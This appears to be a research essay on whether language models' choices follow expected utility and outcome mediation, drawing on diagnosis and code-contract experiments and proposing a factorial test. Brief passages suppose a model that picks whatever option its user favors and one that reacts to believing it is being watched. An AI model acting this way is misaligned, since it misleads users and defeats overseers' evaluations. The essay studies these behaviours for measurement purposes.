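| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 | 14 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 | 22 |

Llama changed its estimates considerably in both cases. DeepSeek passed the test that used a scoring rule, but its estimates were less stable when the prompt stated the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. The second test is more relevant because it changes those consequences. GPT-5 with high reasoning had the most stable estimates.

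The first two columns aren't perfectly comparable. If the spread is an ordinary standard deviation, independent reports under two different prompts should differ by at least that much, but GPT-5 with high reasoning shows a smaller difference. Llama's difference between prompts is too large for this to matter, since its spread would typically make two independent reports from a single prompt differ by only about 14 points.

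Stating the costs when asking for a probability also made the reported probabilities less useful for explaining the decisions of DeepSeek and both versions of GPT-5. Sufficiency failed by a wider margin with these probabilities than with those from the plain prompt, even though the decision prompt stated the same costs. Llama showed a slight improvement.

### Contracts for code

A model's chance of completing a task is another probability that it must estimate for itself. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts to write short Python programs. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. The experiment covered Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All ran without reasoning so that they couldn't solve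 the problem before estimating their chances.

Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts and could see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose the problems so that every model could solve half of them. Accepting a contract has an expected profit of 2p − 1 dollars, where p is the chance of success, so a model that maximizes expected profit should accept when p is above 50%.

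All the models overestimated their chances of success, even after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profits stayed near zero.

Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the decisions were rational given these inflated estimates. They grouped contracts by how much money the model had made so far and found the threshold that best separated accepted from declined contracts in each group. The thresholds correctly classified nearly all decisions. The researchers concluded that the models were approximately rational, and that poor estimates were the main reason for poor results.

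They also derived a utility function from the thresholds. A model at its threshold p is indifferent between accepting and declining, so with current profits w,

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w)

With u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a threshold of 70% at zero profit implies that u(−1) is −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. Losing a dollar therefore matters about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues found risk aversion in every model, at every level of profit.

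Every utility function increased with profit, which they took as further evidence of rationality. But the method guarantees this result. Rearranging the equation shows that the utility of the next dollar is (1 − p)/p times the utility of the previous one, and that ratio is positive for any threshold between 0 and 100%.

So the real evidence is how well the thresholds classify the decisions, but this evidence also has weaknesses. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold below all its estimates classifies 95% of its decisions correctly, even if the estimates don't affect them. The models also gave their estimate before their decision in the same reply. A model that has just written "40%" can make its decision match that number, even if it would otherwise have decided differently. Asking for the decision in a separate context, as Yamin and colleagues did, would be a harder test.

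The risk aversion may come partly from the prompt, which told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to be more careful after failures. The thresholds were fitted separately for each level of profit, and profit depends on past results, so a direct reaction to failure would appear in the fit as a change in the utility of money.

### Costs fitted to decisions

The follow-up by Yamin and colleagues estimates utilities for the same models on the same four diagnosis tasks. It assigns separate penalties to a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral, then uses the logit formula to find the relative penalties that best explain the decisions, given the reported probabilities.

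Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, diagnosing illness has an expected cost of 1 − p, and diagnosing no illness has an expected cost of 4p. An agent that minimizes expected cost should diagnose illness when p is above 50%, diagnose no illness when it is below 12.5%, and defer in between. The table shows how often each model's decision matched the best one under its estimated costs. The last column instead uses the costs the model gave when asked.

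| Model | Plain prompt | Own probability in the prompt | True probability in the prompt | Costs the model reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 54.8% |

The losses that the models said they assigned to errors predicted their decisions poorly, and often exaggerated how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. The estimated losses matched the decisions much better with the plain prompt, but some of those matches were easy to get because the models almost always deferred. In those cases, a very low loss for deferring explains nearly every decision, whatever the probabilities are. Comparing each match rate with the share of the most common action would show how much the probabilities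 improve the match.

Matches became much more common when the prompt included a probability. This makes the high consistency in the contract experiment less surprising, since the models there had also just written down their estimates. Including a probability also changed the models' estimated utilities, which is a problem for any test that states the odds. The models deferred less often, as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis.

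If a new probability affects decisions only by changing expected losses, one should be able to predict its effect without changing the loss assigned to each error. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much each model's losses should fall if it used the true probabilities instead of its own. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the reductions they observed after adding the true probabilities to the prompt. The correlation rose to 0.75 when they estimated the loss assigned to each error from the new decisions, but a better fit was to be expected because those were the decisions they were trying to explain.

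Predictions were more successful when the prompt stated costs instead of probabilities. Predicted and actual reductions correlated at 0.56 when the predictions assumed that the model adopted the stated costs and kept its reported beliefs. The models often adopted the costs only partly. GPT-5's estimated cost ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

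The models became more decisive when the prompt included their own probability estimates, even though this should add no information. If the estimates had already guided their decisions, repeating them should have changed little. Results from tests with stated odds may therefore not carry over to decisions where a model has to estimate the odds itself.

The wording of the prompt allows two less damaging explanations. It said the probability "has been estimated" without naming the source, so a model could reasonably treat the number as a second opinion that confirmed its own. The prompt also asked whether the model could make a decision, and a model might answer "yes" more readily just because it had a number to work with. Researchers could test both explanations by telling the model that the estimate was its own and offering deferral as an ordinary third option.

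## What choices can reveal about the route from belief to action

The models' responses to prompts containing their own estimates suggest that a number can affect a choice in more than one way. A diagram of the possible routes makes it easier to see which ones an experiment can rule out.

### A diagram of the choice

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out which information an optimal decision responds to. These diagrams show variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Some variables are decisions, some are utilities that the agent tries to maximize, and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow into a decision means the agent knows the value of the variable it comes from when choosing. Any other arrow means one variable influences another.

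In the diagram of a lottery question, arrows run from the odds and the wording to the choice, from the odds and the choice to the prize, and from the prize to utility. The wording affects the prize only through the choice. Everitt and colleagues call such an observation nonrequisite, meaning that it gives no further information about utility once we know the agent's choice and everything else it observed. Their example is a program that predicts university grades from applicants' gender and high school. In their hypothetical group of students, the school affects grades and gender doesn't, so an optimal predictor doesn't need to respond to gender.

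Everitt and colleagues say that a variable has a response incentive only if every optimal policy responds to it. An optimal policy may therefore still respond to a variable that has no response incentive, for example by letting the wording break a tie, as in the framing experiments.

The diagram covers what a good decision-maker needs to know, but not what happens between the information and the choice. We can add the chain from belief to evaluation to choice, with the number in the prompt in front. Outcome mediation then means that the belief has no other route to the choice. In symbols,

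P(choice | do(belief = b), do(evaluations = v)) = P(choice | do(evaluations = v))

where "do" marks a value that an experimenter imposes instead of merely observing. With the evaluations held fixed, a change of belief changes nothing.

A prompt can't set a model's evaluations directly. But if beliefs affect choices only through those evaluations, then whenever two beliefs give every option the same evaluation, the model must choose each option as often under one as under the other. The simplest way to keep the evaluations equal is to make an event irrelevant to the outcomes. If every option pays the same in rain as in dry weather, the chance of rain shouldn't affect the choice. This holds whether an agent maximizes expected utility, distorts probabilities, or dislikes unknown odds.

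Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use a similar method to find out what an agent values for its own sake. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because the floor is icy, the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If the mouse learns that the probability of the cheese being on the right has fallen to 0.1, it should go left. It should also go left if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. But if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it should stop responding to the ice, because it cared about its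 position only as a way to reach the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure that recovers the whole diagram from experiments of this kind. Their proof that it works assumes that agents maximize expected utility in every situation and always break ties in the same way, so the procedure can't test whether agents maximize expected utility. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds the objection that the procedure assumes some variables represent utilities, and that it can give different results for two versions of essentially the same causal model. The simpler step, cutting the link between an event and the outcomes, doesn't need these assumptions, provided the model understands that the link is gone.

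### A number in the prompt

An experimenter who changes "60%" to "80%" changes the prompt but does not directly change the model's belief. The mouse in Kenton and colleagues' example adapts to a change only if it is aware of it. They note that people are easy to inform because one can tell them in words. One can also tell a language model the new probability, but the model may not accept it.

Suppose a model initially assigns a 20% chance to rain in a desert town, the prompt's stated chance is 80%, and the model averages the two to get 50%. A prize with a utility of 100 if it rains then has an expected utility of 50, so the model takes a sure prize with a utility of 60 instead. An experimenter who uses the stated odds calculates an expected utility of 80 for the bet and records a mistake, even though the model's choice follows from its belief. Bets on numbered tickets avoid most of this problem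 because the model has no other information about which ticket will win.

Asking for the probability in a separate context is only a partial check, because the model may copy the number from the prompt. A second check has the model choose between a prize if it rains and the same prize if one of r numbered tickets out of 100 wins. The value of r at which the model switches from the rain bet to the ticket bet measures how much weight it gives to rain when it chooses, rather than when it reports a probability.

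A stated probability may also affect the choice without changing any belief about the outcomes. A model might favor whichever option has the largest percentage next to it. Adding an irrelevant percentage would test for this. If 90% of the tickets are blue and the color doesn't affect the prize, the 90% should make no difference to the choice.

### Expected utility without outcome mediation, and the reverse

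An agent that weights probabilities violates expected utility but, as noted earlier, can still satisfy outcome mediation. A model can also pass expected utility tests while violating outcome mediation. Suppose a model maximizes expected utility among lotteries, except that it picks whatever option it believes its user favors. Lottery prompts rarely mention the user's opinion, so this belief doesn't change during the tests and the model passes them all. The user's approval could itself be an outcome the model values, so the experimenter could tell the model that the user will never learn its choice. If the model believes this and the user's opinion still changes its choice, approval can't be the explanation.

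Even the odds may bypass the outcomes. A model that follows the rule "take the lottery when its chance is above 60%" makes the same choices as an agent that values the sure prize at 60 and the large prize at 100. The two differ only when the prizes change. If the large prize becomes worth 200, the agent should switch at 30%, while the rule still switches at 60%. (Decision-sufficiency can't expose the rule either, since the belief alone determines the action.)

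A model could in principle have a separate rule for every combination of prizes, each with the correct threshold. It would then make the same choices as an agent that evaluates outcomes. Choices can therefore show that a model acts as if it uses its beliefs to evaluate outcomes, but not that it contains a separate evaluation step. Testing for such a step requires measuring or changing the model's internals.

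### Beliefs and values that cancel out

An agent can satisfy both expected utility and outcome mediation and still not reveal what it believes. Suppose one agent thinks that rain has a 1/2 chance but counts payoffs double when it rains, perhaps because it needs money more on wet days. Another thinks that rain has a 2/3 chance and counts all payoffs equally. A bet with a utility of x in rain and y in dry weather is worth

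1/2 × 2x + 1/2 × y = x + y/2

to the first agent, and

2/3 × x + 1/3 × y = 2/3 × (x + y/2)

to the second. The second value is always two thirds of the first, so the agents rank all bets identically. Offered 30 in rain or 50 in dry weather, the first agent compares 30 with 25, the second compares 20 with 16.7, and both bet on rain. An agent that put rain at 90% and counted rainy payoffs at 2/9 of their normal value would do the same. The choices reveal only the product of belief and weight, here two to one in favor of rain.

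New evidence doesn't make the two agents choose differently. Suppose a barometer reading is 1.5 times as likely before rain as before dry weather. It raises the first agent's belief in rain from 50% to 60% and the second's from 67% to 75%. Because the first agent counts payoffs in rain double, both agents give rain three times the weight of dry weather when they choose. Comparing bets on rain with a lottery of numbered tickets doesn't distinguish them either. Before the reading, both agents value a prize paid if it rains exactly as much as a two-thirds chance of the same prize from the lottery.

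The agents do behave differently if both accept a stated 50% chance of rain. The first still favors rain by two to one, while the second now treats both kinds of weather equally. But an agent that values payoffs the same in either weather and doesn't believe the stated 50% could also favor rain by two to one. Telling it apart from the first agent requires an assumption from outside the choices, such as that the agent accepts the stated number, reports its probability honestly, or values money the same in all weather. Savage's proof that preferences determine a unique probability relies on an assumption of the last kind.

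Helzner also assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world, so the exact trade-off in the rain example can't arise in his model. Beliefs and utilities still trade off approximately, as described earlier, because expected utility multiplies one by the other.

Helzner proves that choices between lotteries with known odds determine the utilities if the lotteries are varied enough and the experimenter knows the exact choice probabilities. In his simulations, replacing 25 of 50 choices with known-odds choices produced the improvement of less than 1% mentioned earlier, and the typical error in the estimates didn't measurably change.

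The noise in the simulated choices explains much of this. The agents followed the logit formula with utilities from 0 to 1 and a typical precision of 1, so a typical agent would pick the best outcome over the worst only 73% of the time. Suppose all 25 known-odds choices compare a middle outcome with an even chance of the best and worst. If the agent is close to indifferent, the estimate of the middle outcome's utility has a standard error of about 0.4, even if we know the precision exactly. That is no better than guessing a number between 0 and 1. With a precision of 20, the standard error falls to about 0.02.

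The tiny improvement is therefore a result about very noisy agents and lotteries that Helzner didn't design for the purpose. He suggests testing better-targeted lotteries. Language models may also be much less noisy. In an experiment where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between insurance claims, he set the typical precision to about 20 before looking at the choices.

Repeating the same comparisons wouldn't have revealed the beliefs in that experiment, though. The model of beliefs had 64 adjustable numbers after removing redundant ones, but the 30 claims gave at most 29 independent differences in expected utility. Repetition would only have measured those differences more precisely.

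### Utilities that depend on the prompt

Everything so far assumes that the prompt can't change what the agent wants. Without that restriction, expected utility excludes nothing. Let a(x) be the action that a model takes after reading prompt x, let θ be the true state of the world, and define

u(a, θ, x) = 1 if a = a(x), and 0 otherwise

If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever action the model takes and 0 to every alternative, the model maximizes expected utility whatever it believes. This holds even for a model that prefers the safe program when the prompt mentions lives saved and the gamble when it mentions lives lost, or one that takes every lottery whose description has an even number of letters.

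The restriction that Yamin and colleagues impose removes the arrow from the prompt to utility in the diagram. It still allows for prompts that give a good reason to choose differently, such as a patient's allergy to a drug. The experimenter can treat recovery and an allergic reaction as separate outcomes and keep a single utility function for all prompts.

The line between belief and preference is also partly a convention. An agent's preferences might vary with a patient's symptoms, and so with whether the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues point out that no observation can distinguish this agent from one with beliefs about the illness. They count anything that carries information about the true state as part of the belief.

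### An exact test for finite data

When one formula for beliefs and utilities fails to fit the observed choices, another might have fit them. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews discusses a test that avoids this problem by checking whether any combination of beliefs and utility function, within a broad class, would produce those choices. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published the condition for this test in 2015.

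The agent divides a budget between claims that each pay $1 in one state of the world, such as rain, and nothing otherwise. The prices change from round to round. Suppose the agent makes these purchases:

| Round | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | $1 | $1 | 40 | 60 |

In round 1, the agent buys more rain claims although they cost twice as much. If it isn't risk-seeking, it must consider rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. In round 2, the prices are equal and it buys more dry claims, so it must consider dry weather at least as likely as rain. No single belief fits both rounds. The purchases would still pass the budget test that Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, because the second bundle would have cost $140 in round 1, when the agent had only $80.

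The Echenique–Saito condition extends this reasoning to any number of states and rounds. It applies to every list of purchase pairs in which the first purchase in each pair is larger than the second, and each state and each round appears as often among the larger purchases as among the smaller ones. Dividing the price of the larger purchase by the price of the smaller one gives a ratio for each pair, and the product of these ratios must never exceed 1. In the example, the pairs are 30 rain claims against 20 dry claims and 60 dry claims against 40 rain claims. The product is 2/1 × 1/1 = 2, which violates the condition.

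The balancing makes the agent's beliefs and budgets cancel out, leaving only the declining value of extra money, which can't explain buying more at higher prices. A linear program can check all such lists at once. The choices satisfy the condition if and only if they fit some belief and some utility function that increases with money but never at a growing rate.

Andrews also turns the condition into a score, E, by ignoring comparisons between purchases that are too similar. A score of 1 means that the choices pass. In the example, 20 is two thirds of 30 and 40 is two thirds of 60, and the contradiction disappears only when the test ignores differences of that size, so E is 2/3.

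Once an agent passes, these choices can reveal nothing more about whether it maximizes subjective expected utility. A pass doesn't reveal the agent's belief, because the agent that counts rainy payoffs double passes just as easily as the agent that thinks the probability of rain is 2/3. It also doesn't show that stated odds matter, since an agent that always buys equal numbers of both claims would pass. To test whether stated odds affect the agent's choices, an experimenter would have to run the rounds at two stated probabilities, such as 20% and 80%, and check that the belief needed to fit the purchases moves from one to the other.

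A failure also has several possible causes. The agent may be risk-seeking or averse to unknown odds. Money may also be worth different amounts in different weather, and if that difference varied with the sum involved, the purchases in the table would be consistent. Echenique and Saito give a separate condition for that case. Noise can also cause a failure, because small variations between queries may make a model's purchases inconsistent when two amounts are close. Averaging repeated purchases and comparing the score with a simulated noisy agent's would help with this.

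In August 2026, Andrews reported that no test of this kind on language models appeared to exist. No later one has been found, though a recent one may exist. Even a good result would need careful interpretation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that the results of related tests depend on the prompt, the model version and the subject, and recommends using them to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function.

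### Exercises and hypothetical answers

A model might pass a lottery test because it recognizes a textbook exercise. Training data contain many problems that require multiplying prizes by probabilities, and several reasoning models chose between money gambles almost exactly as a payoff-maximizing agent would. In such answers, the probabilities do affect the choice by weighting the outcomes. But the model may value the outcomes this way only in the exercise, with no connection to anything that guides it in other tasks.

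When prizes are in dollars, it is hard to rule out that a model is only applying the textbook method of multiplying each prize by its probability, because the prompt supplies both numbers. A holiday or a change in the law has no standard numerical value. To predict choices between lotteries over these outcomes, the experimenter must first measure the model's own utilities, and a model that has only learned the textbook method has no obvious numbers to use. Removing the percentages also makes the exercise less recognizable. If a model responds to a 70% chance in a gamble but not to equally strong evidence in an ordinary task, it has learned something narrower than expected utility.

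The answers may also be purely hypothetical. A model that chooses a lottery when asked might not take the same risk while carrying out a task. The diagnosis experiments give some reason for concern, because what models said about how bad different errors would be predicted their decisions poorly. But those decisions were also answers about described patients, so they don't show how a model acts when it has tools.

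Researchers can measure this difference by posing the same choice in two forms. In the first, the model states which of two suppliers it would prefer, given their chances of delivering on time. In the second, it has a budget and an ordering tool, and must place an order. If it switches suppliers at a 60% chance of on-time delivery in the first form and at 90% in the second, the choices within each form might still satisfy expected utility, but with different utilities. The hypothetical answers would then mispredict the orders.

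### A factorial experiment

A factorial experiment varies several factors at once and tests every combination. The most useful factors for testing outcome mediation are the odds, how outcomes depend on the uncertain event, and the source of the belief.

Suppose a model plans a trader's day. It can accept a job that brings fair sales for certain, or run a market stall selling umbrellas, ice cream or bread. Umbrellas sell excellently in rain and poorly in dry weather, and ice cream does the reverse. Bread sells slightly better than fair in any weather. The job and the stall are under the same roof, so rain doesn't make one less pleasant than the other. The model's earlier choices were varied enough to separate utility from probability weighting, and they imply utilities of 0 for poor sales, 60 for fair sales and 100 for excellent sales.

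Some prompts state a chance of rain, from 10% to 90%. Others give the model a record of comparable days or a weather report without numbers. The experimenter uses bets against numbered tickets to find records and reports that have the same effect as each stated chance. The table shows when several kinds of agent would run each stall.

| Hypothesis | Umbrellas | Ice cream | Bread | Change of source |
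|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Rain above 60% | Rain below 40% | Equally often at all odds | No effect |
| Outcome mediation with weighted probabilities (γ = 0.685) | Rain above 72% | Rain below 28% | Equally often at all odds | No effect |
| Payoffs count double in rain | Rain above 43% | Rain below 25% | Equally often at all odds | No effect |
| Direct reaction: no stall if rain is more likely than not | Never | Rain below 40% | Only if rain is at most 50% | No effect |
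| Odds ignored | Same choice at all odds | Same choice at all odds | Same choice at all odds | No effect |
| Textbook exercise | Rain above 60% | Rain below 40% | Equally often at all odds | Weaker response without numbers |

An experiment with ice cream alone would miss a direct reaction to rain. Expected utility requires the model to turn down the ice cream stall when the chance of rain is above 40%, so a rule against stalls in likely rain would lead to the same choices. The umbrella stall reveals the rule, because the model declines it exactly when it should accept. Bread gives the cleanest test because the chance of rain doesn't affect bread sales, so a change in the choice can't come from expected sales under any of the evaluation rules above. The bread stall should be only slightly better than the job. If it were much better, the model might always choose it, and a small direct effect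 wouldn't show.

The umbrella and ice cream stalls together help separate distorted probabilities from unequal values. Probability weighting that pulls stated probabilities toward 50% moves the two switching points apart, from 60% and 40% to 72% and 28%. Counting rainy payoffs double lowers both, to 43% and 25%. But a model that reads a stated 50% chance of rain as 67%, and adjusts other odds in the same way, would also switch at 43% and 25%. Changing the source of the belief can help distinguish these two explanations. A model that distrusts the stated number should behave differently when it sees a record of rainy days, while extra weight on rainy payoffs should persist. If the shift is equally strong with either source, the choices can't show which explanation is right.

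A model that avoids unknown odds would switch at the usual points when given a stated probability. With the weather report, however, it would run the umbrella stall only if the chance of rain was higher than 60%, and the ice cream stall only if it was lower than 40%. The vagueness of the report would also affect its ticket bets, so the experimenter should check them by swapping the winning and losing weather, as in Ellsberg's urn experiment.

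The design has 81 combinations of nine levels of odds, three stalls and three sources. Presenting each as both a question and a task with a booking tool doubles this to 162. Querying each version 40 times, 20 in each order of the options, takes 6,480 queries, plus those for the ticket bets and the utilities. That is far fewer than the 25,920 queries in the experiment on choosing and pricing bets, though close choices would need more repetitions.

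The experiment varies only beliefs about the weather. A model could pass every part of it and still react directly to a belief that someone is watching, that its user wants a certain answer, or that an option breaks a rule. Testing for each of these reactions would require a separate version of the bread stall that varies the belief while holding the outcomes fixed.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers an ideal agent that chooses optimally under every mixture of a broad set of changes to its environment. It proves that, for almost all decision problems that meet its assumptions, the agent's choices determine the causes of its utility and their probabilities. The proof finds the mixture proportions at which the best decision switches, much as Ramsey's method finds the odds at which an agent is indifferent. But the proof assumes that the agent chooses optimally, and it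 is disputed whether language models do.
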